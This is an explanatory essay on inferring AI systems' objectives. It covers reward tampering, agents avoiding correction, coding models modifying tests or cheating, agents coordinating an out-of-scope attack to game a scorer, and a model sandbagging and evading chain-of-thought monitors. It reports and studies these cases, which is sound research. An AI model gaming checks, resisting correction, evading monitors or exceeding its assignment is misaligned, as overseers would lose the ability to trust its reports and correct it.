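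Yudkowsky responded to the lookup table case in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008). GLUT stands for "giant lookup table" and GAZP for "generalized anti-zombie principle", which he uses against the idea of zombies, beings that talk about their experiences exactly as we do but have none. The principle is roughly that if a change doesn't affect what causes you to talk about your experiences, we shouldn't expect it to remove them. When you say that your tooth hurts, the pain is presumably part of why you say it.

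The table looks like a counterexample because it will print "my tooth hurts" without containing any pain. Yudkowsky asks how the right answers got there. For every table that produces sensible conversation, unimaginably many print nonsense, so something has to explain why the builders ended up with a sensible one. They could have simulated a person in every possible conversation and recorded what she said, but then the simulated person did the thinking in advance. If the table came about by pure chance, that would be no more reason to expect conscious-sounding talk without minds than a monkey typing out *Hamlet* would be to expect plays without playwrights.

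This is a good answer to anyone who uses the table to show that such talk needs no mind at any stage, but it would be little comfort to the sweetheart's lover. Suppose her remarks come from a table that its builders filled by simulating a woman who loved him. If simulated people can love, someone did love him while the builders were at work, but nobody is glad to see him when he comes home tonight. He is like a widower playing old recordings, except that he doesn't know it.

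The difference between mechanism and history matters here, as it did for the engine and the watch. If the man wants someone to have loved him, the table's origin can fulfil his desire, but only the present mechanism can fulfil a desire for someone to love him now. Even the first desire may go unfulfilled if the programmers wrote the replies by imagining what their aunt would say, because then all the thinking in the table's history was theirs, and they may never have heard of him.

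### Two hands in one bucket

People also have preferences about their own minds. Someone who hopes to survive by having a computer replace her brain presumably wants her own kind of experience to continue, and it wouldn't be enough that her family couldn't tell the difference. torekp wrote the story of Gal with this in mind, and *On desiring subjective states (post 3 of 3)* makes the connection through another imaginary case.

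Carol keeps her left hand in hot water and her right hand in ice water for a few minutes. She then puts both into lukewarm water, which feels chilly to the left hand and hot to the right. At first she guesses its temperature badly. She practises with a thermometer, using water between 10 and 35°C, until she can judge correctly with either hand. When the water is at 20°C, she says "about 20" for each hand. But the water still feels very different to her two hands, and she has only learned to correct for the difference. torekp hadn't run the experiment, but he expected people to be able to learn this because they do well at similar tasks.

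So two different sensations can lead to the same correct answer, and Carol needn't value them equally. torekp then imagines someone offering to replace the felt qualities of all her senses with ones she has never known, while leaving her judgements as accurate as before. He thinks she could reasonably refuse. She could refuse even more firmly if the offer covered her emotions, and she might doubt that the resulting person would be her.

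One reader objected that the cold sensation should count as part of the observable behaviour. This is right about the example as told. Carol says the water feels different to each hand, so an observer who asks about more than temperature can tell the two sensations apart. Her case shows only that the same performance on *one task* can go with different experiences, not that two beings could behave alike in everything, including what they say about how things feel, and still differ in experience.

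To say what would have to stay the same for Carol's experience to continue, torekp relies on a distinction between three things:

- **Function** is which output goes with which input. Asked for 12 × 15, anything that can multiply gives 180.
- **Algorithm** is the series of steps that leads from one to the other. One person remembers that 12 × 15 is 180, while another adds 120 and 60.
- **Material** is what carries out the steps, such as neurons, silicon or a pencil and paper.

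Block's machine and the aunt would have the same function in conversation but use very different algorithms. A faithful simulation of her brain would use her algorithm but run on different material. In the story of Gal, acceleration stands for function, combustion for algorithm and the engine's metal for material. torekp leans heavily towards thinking that the algorithm is what matters, and says this is why he made Gal indifferent to the metal.

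He thinks this means that people who want to upload their minds to a computer need whole brain emulation, which simulates the brain's own workings, and not just a program that has learned to imitate them. He expected superhuman AI to be able to imitate particular people before anyone could emulate a brain, so would-be uploaders would have to choose between an imitation now and an emulation later. A reader doubted that they would face this choice, and took *GAZP vs. GLUT* to argue that the only feasible way to imitate a particular brain *perfectly* is to carry out computations that play the same roles as its mental states. That may be true, but an imitation could be far from perfect and still convince a person's friends, and anyone offered one would still face the choice.

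Another reader suspected torekp of unknowingly assuming that mind and matter are separate. torekp replied that "subjective" can just mean "in your head", and that there can still be objective facts about what is in your head. The same reader, much like Danaher, wanted to judge beings by their behaviour and not by their algorithm. He thought it very odd to deny that something behaviourally identical to a person contains a person. He also granted that Carol may decide for herself what she counts as *her*. The two points are compatible because an imitation of Carol might be a person who deserves as much consideration as anyone else, even if Carol has not survived.

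Not everyone wants their experience to stay the same. A third reader had taught himself to echolocate, partly to find out what it would feel like. He thought an uploaded mind guaranteed to perceive exactly as before would be a lost opportunity, because he would rather see in every direction at once. torekp answered that he was happy to gain new kinds of experience and worried only about losing the old ones.

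The analogy also obscures a difference between Carol and Gal. Gal wants combustion, so once she knows that a car burns fuel in its cylinders, she knows it has what she wants. Carol wants water to go on feeling cold and music to go on sounding as it does, and she cares about the algorithm only if those experiences depend on it. Whether they do depends on facts about consciousness, whatever her preferences are. If the philosopher John Searle is right that consciousness depends on the causal powers of the brain's biology, the material matters too, and a perfect emulation might feel nothing.

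Even if the algorithm is what matters, someone has to decide in how much detail to copy it. A description of a brain could cover every molecule, every nerve cell or only the broad flow of information, and a program might match Carol at one of these levels but not another. A reader suggested simulating the important processes as closely as possible "just to be sure", which is a sensible precaution because nobody knows how much detail is enough. Carol could read every line of the emulation's program and still not know whether the water would feel cold, whereas Gal can check for pistons by lifting the hood.

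## What an artificial system aims at: its reward signal or the state of the world

Nobody knows whether an emulation of Carol would feel anything. But a machine needn't feel anything to have an objective, if its objective is whatever it ranks its possible actions by. We can then ask about a machine, as we did about Gal, whether receiving all the signs of success without succeeding would meet its objective.

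The question arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The training repeats four steps:

1. The system receives an observation, such as a camera image.
2. It takes an action, which may change its surroundings.
3. It receives a number, the reward signal, which its designers intend to be high when it does the task well.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the system so that it more often takes the actions that led to high reward.

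The reward signal depends on sensors and programs, which can be wrong about the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that discovers a fault in its GPS receiver. The fault lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving.

### The delusion box

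Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a "delusion box", a mechanism that sits between an agent, which observes and acts, and the rest of the world. If the world sends the observation *e*, the agent receives *d*(*e*), where *d* is a program that the agent can rewrite. At first *d* leaves every observation unchanged. They ask which of four idealised agents would rewrite it for their own benefit.

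| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Its reward signal | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged by its observations | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent uses the box because Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of observations alone, so a faked arrival counts as an arrival. In effect, the experience account is true of this agent. The knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone because it learns nothing about the world from observations that it wrote itself. That makes it reliable, but it seeks only knowledge, and passengers want a car that takes them places.

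The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability that it does, and let *r* be the average reward the agent expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P*, because the box, if it exists, can supply a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P·r* + (1 − *P*), since the agent might get full reward in a world that has no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

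*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If honest work earns 0.8 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 83 per cent sure that there is one.

"Delusion" is a slightly misleading word for what this agent does, because it can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations accurate, so it needn't believe anything false. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason. Such an agent would not necessarily be passive or harmless. They consider a world that can alter the agent's program, which could end its supply of reward. In a simple case, the best strategy for a reward maximiser is the same as for an agent whose only task is to preserve its own program.

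### Scoring the world instead of the signal

Suppose the car knows about the fault in its GPS receiver. If it drives, it has a 0.8 chance of reaching the destination. If it exploits the fault, the receiver will certainly report that the car has arrived, but the car will still be in the garage.

| | Drive | Alter the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward signal | 0.8 | 1 |
| Probability of being at the destination | 0.8 | 0 |

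An agent that maximises its reward signal expects 0.8 from driving and 1 from altering the sensor, so it alters the sensor. An agent that scores predicted states of the world by its present objective gives driving 0.8 and altering the sensor 0, so it drives. Someone might similarly refuse the experience machine because they want to write a real novel. The two agents agree about all the facts, including that the altered sensor would give a false reading, so better information would not make the reward maximiser drive.

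Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a way to build the agent that drives. It first learns a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then computes utility, the quantity it maximises, from the states that the model describes. Since it can't be sure which states are the real ones, it takes an average:

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*) · *u*(*h*, *z*),

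where *h* is the agent's history, *z* is one possible sequence of hidden states, and *P*(*z* | *h*) is the probability that the model gives to *z*. If the model says there is a 0.9 chance that the car has arrived, the utility is 0.9, whatever the GPS receiver shows.

Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, so he judged them reasonably happy. Watching a film wouldn't change this judgement, because he knows films are make-believe.

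Hibbard proved that an agent in a small artificial environment would not overwrite its observations if its utility came from matching a hidden variable. The agent has to infer this variable from two others that it can see. The variables follow a fixed pattern, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that the pattern breaks. If the agent overwrote its observations, it would miss the breaks and its guesses would get worse. Hibbard notes that if the pattern never broke, an agent that had learned it would no longer need its observations. It might then not object to a false signal, although people relying on the same sensor to monitor it probably would object.

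An agent could also cheat by rewriting its objective. The car might change its program so that sitting in the garage counted as success. Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the agent scores all future states by its present objective. A standard agent maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ) over future times *t*, where *S*ₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the agent's objective at time *t*. The remedy replaces this with the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ), where *k* is the present time. The car then gains nothing by rewriting its objective, because sitting in the garage doesn't count as success under its present one.

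Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simple game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial objective mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change its objective itself by stepping on certain tiles. What it does depends on how it plans:

- A standard reward maximiser changes its objective so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collects both.
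- An agent that scores the future by its present objective, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that scores the future by its present objective, but plans as if it will always act on that objective, has no reason to avoid the user. It gets corrected and collects diamonds.

The rock collector resembles Gal, who turned down "motivational reform". Refusing is reasonable for a customer but a serious problem in a machine whose designers made a mistake. The diamond collector avoids the problem by ignoring a fact about its own future. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these designs depends on whether protecting the objective from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

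### A model learned through the same sensors

Both proposals are weak in that the agent learns its model of the world from its observations. In the example, the car's model assigned a probability *q* of 0 to being at the destination after altering the sensor. A car that had learned its location only from GPS might have a model in which its location is whatever the receiver reports. Then *q* would be 1, and the car would alter the sensor even though its objective is about the world. It would do the same for any *q* above 0.8.

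Everitt and colleagues describe two requirements for avoiding this. First, some possible observation must reveal the car's true progress, because otherwise training a model to predict observations does not encourage it to represent that progress. A camera would help, since it would eventually show the garage door. Second, the program that computes the reward must interpret the model's representation correctly. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An objective written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour if it were used with the second.

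Hibbard acknowledges the related difficulty that designers have to specify the objective before the agent has learned its model, perhaps with a description such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent must then find something in the model that fits. This resembles the problem of what Gal's brother means by "engine". If arrivals and GPS reports of arrivals always occurred together while the car was learning, its history alone doesn't determine which of them its objective is about.

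An objective can also be about the wrong thing from the start. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some utility functions assign high utility directly to self-delusion, so defining utility over states does not rule it out. Similarly, a driver who wanted only the roar would be satisfied with Fuller's speaker.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends Hibbard's approach by observing that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true, but ordinary experience tends to expose mistakes of that kind, whereas a car that confuses its location with its GPS reading will see its mistake confirmed whenever it checks the receiver. An agent that looks for the action its model rates most highly will also tend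 to find the cases in which the model is too optimistic. Under these proposals, an agent has no reason to fool a sensor if its model predicts that the sensor would then be wrong, but the proposals can't ensure that the model predicts this.

### Whether training on reward produces a reward seeker

Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser seeks reward because they defined it that way. Whatever a language model ends up aiming at is a product of its training, because developers don't define its objective in the same sense.

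Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a system on reward needn't make it want reward. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms that use reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins at those moments, so the training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may have no reason to press it, because its training never strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of the button. If it aims at a tidy room, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

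Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this need not favour systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If only tidying earns reward, a robot that aims at tidiness does as well in training as one that aims at reward. Brandt made a similar point about people and their past happiness.

Turner is right that reward seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. But if the two robots do equally well in training, training doesn't rule out the reward seeker. Language models also learn about rewards and graders from their pretraining text. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward seeking more likely than he first thought, because reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward that the model already does. So we need experiments to find out what trained systems aim at.

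Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested something close to this. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 model on documents stating that its grader rewards either task completion or honesty. They then gave each version a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in o3's reinforcement learning broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after training on the task-completion documents, but only 9 per cent of the time after training on the honesty documents. Apollo Research, which worked on the study with OpenAI, gives figures of 40 and 24 per cent for an earlier version, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

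This is good evidence that the model's behaviour had come to depend on what it believed the grader would reward. That dependence would be hard to explain if the model cared only about keeping promises, or only about finishing tasks. But the model may not want reward for its own sake. It could treat the grader's standards as evidence of what its developers want, just as a new employee might work out what a company values from how it awards bonuses.

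A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it aims at reward or at the state of the world. OpenAI published an example in which a model tried to work out which answer would "maximize final reward", and used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical essay on LessWrong, quotes the researchers' caveat that such reasoning may be hard to classify as terminal or instrumental. Gal also had trouble telling which of the two her own preference was.

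### Passing the check without doing the task

A system can also score well by exploiting a gap in how its work is checked, without altering its sensors or its objective. Everitt and colleagues don't count this as reward tampering. Such exploits are a particular problem for coding models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers mostly train and evaluate these models with hidden tests. Passing the tests counts as solving the problem, although a program can pass without doing what the user asked.

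That study began as a search for difficult training tasks. A review of leading models' attempts found that cheating was pervasive, though the models differed in how often they cheated and how far they went. Some identified the setting as a benchmark and exploited it anyway.

Researchers can distinguish passing the tests from doing the task by setting tasks that nobody can pass legitimately. *Truthgate* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, which alters existing coding problems to create such tasks. An honest model should fail all of them, but leading models often pass. Some modify the tests, which is close to altering the sensor.

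*EvilGenie* (2025) found cheating in all three of the commercial coding agents it examined, but among Anthropic's reasoning models the rate fell over time and as the models became more capable. All three agents cheated far more on ambiguous problems, perhaps because the tests are a better guide than the instructions when the instructions don't settle what the program should do.

Cheating can also make it hard to say what a model is capable of. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes humans, that a model can complete half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. It detected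 a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depends enormously on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

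The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Its tests aren't reliable at anything like 270 hours, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures is also a problem, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have solved it legitimately. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

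In one task, the model found hidden code that set out the expected answer. That would have satisfied someone who only wanted the answer. METR wanted to know whether the model could work the answer out, so it cared about the process, just as a chess player doesn't want her opponent to lose on purpose.

None of this shows that GPT-5.6 Sol aims at reward. Its training may simply have strengthened whatever behaviour got programs past tests, which would fit Turner's account. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

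METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour. But METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

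## Judging which objective an artificial system pursues

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating doesn't establish whether the model wants reward, because almost any behaviour fits more than one objective. An observer needs some way to choose between them.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

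The agent still got past the obstacles, so it had kept its skill. It had apparently learned to go right, which in training worked as well as going to the coin. In this kind of failure, called "goal misgeneralization", a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

Nobody could have discovered this by watching the agent in the training levels. Bayes' theorem shows why:

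odds after the evidence = odds before × *P*(behaviour | aims at coin) / *P*(behaviour | aims at end).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. In training, an agent with either objective would run to the far right, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many levels we watch. Suppose, for illustration, that we move the coin, and that an agent pursuing the coin goes to it with probability 0.95, while one pursuing the end of the level does so with probability 0.05. If the agent goes to the coin, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Someone who had thought the two objectives equally likely should now be 95 per cent confident that the agent is pursuing the coin.

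The figure of 0.05 assumes that the agent rarely picks up the coin by accident, but in the real game it often does. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so the trained agent probably collected most of its coins in passing. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it 55.5 per cent of the time, one success multiplies the odds that the agent is pursuing the coin by only 0.95/0.555, or about 1.7. The agent also ran straight past coins, which is better evidence of what it was pursuing.

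Further tests can distinguish objectives that the first test could not. The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than just moving right, so Langosco and colleagues made a wall that it could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. They also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. In training, the target had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward didn't determine which choice was right.

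A system's training is also evidence of its objective. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go after it later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere. An observer who knows that the coin moved during training therefore has some reason to expect the agent to seek the coin, even before running any test.

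### If the system can recognise a test

These calculations assume that the system acts on its objective during the test. A more capable system might want to reach the end but go to the coin whenever it recognises that someone is testing it. Let *t* be the probability that it recognises the test. The probability that this system goes to the coin is then

0.95*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*).

The table shows how far one test moves the odds, using the same invented figures.

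| Chance of recognising the test | It goes to the coin | It ignores the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 for "coin" | 19 to 1 for "end" |
| 0.5 | 1.9 to 1 for "coin" | 10 to 1 for "end" |
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 1 for "coin" | 2.8 to 1 for "end" |
| 1 | No change | No change |

As *t* rises, good behaviour loses most of its value as evidence long before bad behaviour does. At *t* = 0.9, it would take about thirty good results to match the 19 to 1 that a single good result gave before. This assumes that whether the system recognises one test is independent of whether it recognises the others. If all thirty tests share a feature that reveals they are tests, the last twenty-nine results add almost nothing.

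### Wanting the opposite and always getting it wrong

Even if we could watch a system in every possible situation, we would still face a harder problem, which is that behaviour doesn't determine the reward. Computer scientists who try to infer rewards from behaviour have known this since the work of Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which actions are best. The ambiguity about the coin matters, but observers can resolve it by watching the agent in enough different environments.

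Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that more environments need not resolve. It arises because agents may be irrational. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what it wants into behaviour π:

*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer both the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. But every reward function fits the policy if we choose a suitable planner. For example, when Gal buys a car with a combustion engine, she may want combustion and be good at getting what she wants, she may want nothing and simply behave this way, or she may hate combustion and reliably choose what she hates.

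Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle what Gal wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward. Reversing both what Gal wants and how she plans leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds little more than two minus signs to the program. The theory that she wants nothing may be simpler than the sensible one, because its program only has to describe what she does. Program length depends on the programming language, so they defend these claims only for "reasonable" languages. They conclude that we need assumptions about how rational people are, which we can't get from observation alone.

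*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* claims that whether someone has a particular preference is a matter of interpretation, not a fact about the world. The interpretation feels natural because human beings instinctively interpret one another in the same way. A commenter, Veedrac, replied with a comparison to temperature. Higher numbers on a temperature scale could mean hotter or colder, and we can't tell from simplicity which scale someone is using, but it is still an objective fact that some things are hotter than others. Veedrac thought it equally objective that he likes some things more than others.

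Veedrac's position seems stronger, at least about people. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour and simplicity together don't determine a person's preferences, which leaves open whether something else does, such as how the person feels or how their brain reaches decisions.

A system that competently seeks coins will behave the same as one that aims to avoid coins but always picks the worst plan for that aim, unless somebody repairs the second one's planning. This double reversal hardly matters for predicting behaviour, though it would matter to someone who wanted to satisfy the system's preferences. A developer trying to predict what the system will do next has more reason to worry about objectives like "coin" and "end", which lead to different actions as soon as the coin moves.

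### Goals as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett judged whether a system has goals by whether attributing goals to it helps us predict what it does. When we take what he called the "intentional stance", we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, a player who assumes that a chess program wants to win will anticipate its moves better than one who tries to trace the electricity through its circuits.

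MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Their simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. Describe how a mouse with that goal would behave at every level of competence, assuming as little else about it as possible.
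3. Find the description that best predicts the real mouse.
4. Subtract the accuracy of predicting its moves at random.

Accuracy here is the average logarithm of the probability the description assigned to each of the mouse's moves. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best description scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and random prediction scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. Goal-directedness would be 0.69 for a mouse that always went towards the cheese and 0 for one that moved at random.

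The score is sensible in some ways. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made a goal progressively easier to reach, and the score of an agent that pursued it perfectly kept falling. Success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying, just as picking up a coin that lies in its path is weak evidence that an agent wanted the coin. But a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because the cheese predicts its movements equally well. The researchers note that anyone who objects to this can put a minus sign on the score in such cases.

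More seriously, the score covers only the situations the system meets. In the CoinRun training levels, the agent would score the same for pursuing the coin as for pursuing the end of the level. The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher thinks to measure, so a low score may only mean that the relevant outcome wasn't measured. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest that examining a system's internal workings could have advantages, though in 2024 they thought behavioural methods were more practical for the time being.

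Varying the circumstances partly solves this problem, as Singer saw when he changed where his friend would dine. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The rock therefore isn't an agent under this definition, even if describing it as one might be useful.

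A system's history can matter even when an agent is defined by its behaviour. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They say the same about most reinforcement learning systems, since a trained system usually can't adapt until someone retrains it.

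This explains how training in CoinRun can be directed at the coin while the agent it produces is not. Training would have produced a different agent if the coin had been elsewhere, but the finished agent runs right wherever the coin is. Language models are less rigid than the CoinRun agent because they can read about a change and respond to it without retraining.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. They ask whether a mouse that goes after cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether cream cheese would do. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. Random wandering would then be a perfect way of reaching the black hole, and whether the mouse counts as seeking it depends on how we set up the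 model. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They think looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide which internal states count as goals.

No experiment will yield a complete list of everything a mouse wants, but people rarely need one. To find out whether an agent will fetch a coin from a new place, a researcher only has to distinguish between objectives that would lead to different behaviour there. Similarly, a researcher can leave open whether the mouse wants this particular cheese or any cheese until someone plans to swap the cheese.

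### What a system writes while it reasons

Observers could judge the CoinRun agent's objective only from its movements. Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and observers can use it to distinguish between motives that lead to the same act.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large test of its agents' ability to exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000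 messages and files.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them on impossible tasks. The attack alone could have suggested that they wanted to steal the answers. Many were already very confident that their own task had no legitimate solution. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

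Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. This is weak evidence against the idea that each agent cared only about its own score. Some of the volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose by helping.

The transcripts are imperfect evidence. They omit a small part of the activity, and about 7 per cent contain some altered records of what the agents did, though the alterations METR found were all minor. The text was also far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

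The biggest gap in the evidence about motives is probably that the investigators couldn't run the main model. If an agent writes that it is joining an attack to help its peers, the obvious check is to put it in the same position with no peers to help and see whether it still attacks. Without that check, we can't tell whether the stated reason caused the behaviour or merely accompanied it. The same doubt applies when people explain why they refused the experience machine.

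Reading a model's reasoning also helps only if the model writes down what matters. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's report on the model's capabilities and risks. OpenAI measures "monitorability" by how much incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour appears in its chain of thought, both in ordinary conditions and in conditions that encourage the model to evade monitoring. In the standard tests, Astra was less monitorable than earlier models.

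OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. In testing, Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they are evidence of what Astra can do, not of which objective it pursues. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary text, but it says the results show the importance of developing ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

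The same document reports encouraging evidence from behaviour. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. It also did better at staying within the scope of its instructions. But the number of correct flags is the number of times a model misbehaves multiplied by the fraction of those cases the monitor catches, so halving either one would halve the flags. OpenAI's other tests make it plausible that Astra misbehaves less often, but because it is harder to monitor, we can't assume that the fraction caught has stayed the same.

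### Looking under the hood

If neither behaviour nor stated reasons settle which objective a system pursues, the next step is to examine its internals. Langosco and colleagues did this with the CoinRun agent, which had a policy that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward to expect from each position. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference to them. This supports what the agent's behaviour had already suggested, that it didn't value the coin.

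But the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the end wall, whereas the policy moved the agent through the wall and onwards. Someone who took the critic's estimates to be the agent's objective would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall all 114 times. The question of which of the two reflected the agent's real objective may have no answer. Unlike Gal, who can open a hood and recognise a piston, a researcher who finds a number inside a network still has to show what it does.

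Large language models don't come with a part labelled as a critic, so investigators have to look for the relevant structure themselves. Researchers have tested whether this is possible by giving a model a hidden objective or behaviour and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal its objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were rewarded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in that exercise detected the objective. In another exercise, investigators who could only interact with the models could not identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

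Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the result covers only one model and one objective. Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader, repeatable test. They gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They used two ways of implanting each behaviour and two ways of training the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times, making ten guesses each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

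| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many varied openings that the model had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

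The three best methods worked without examining or altering the model's internal activity, and used a second AI model to supply variety. Methods that did examine or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. On the models trained more robustly against confessing, they did slightly worse on average than conversation alone.

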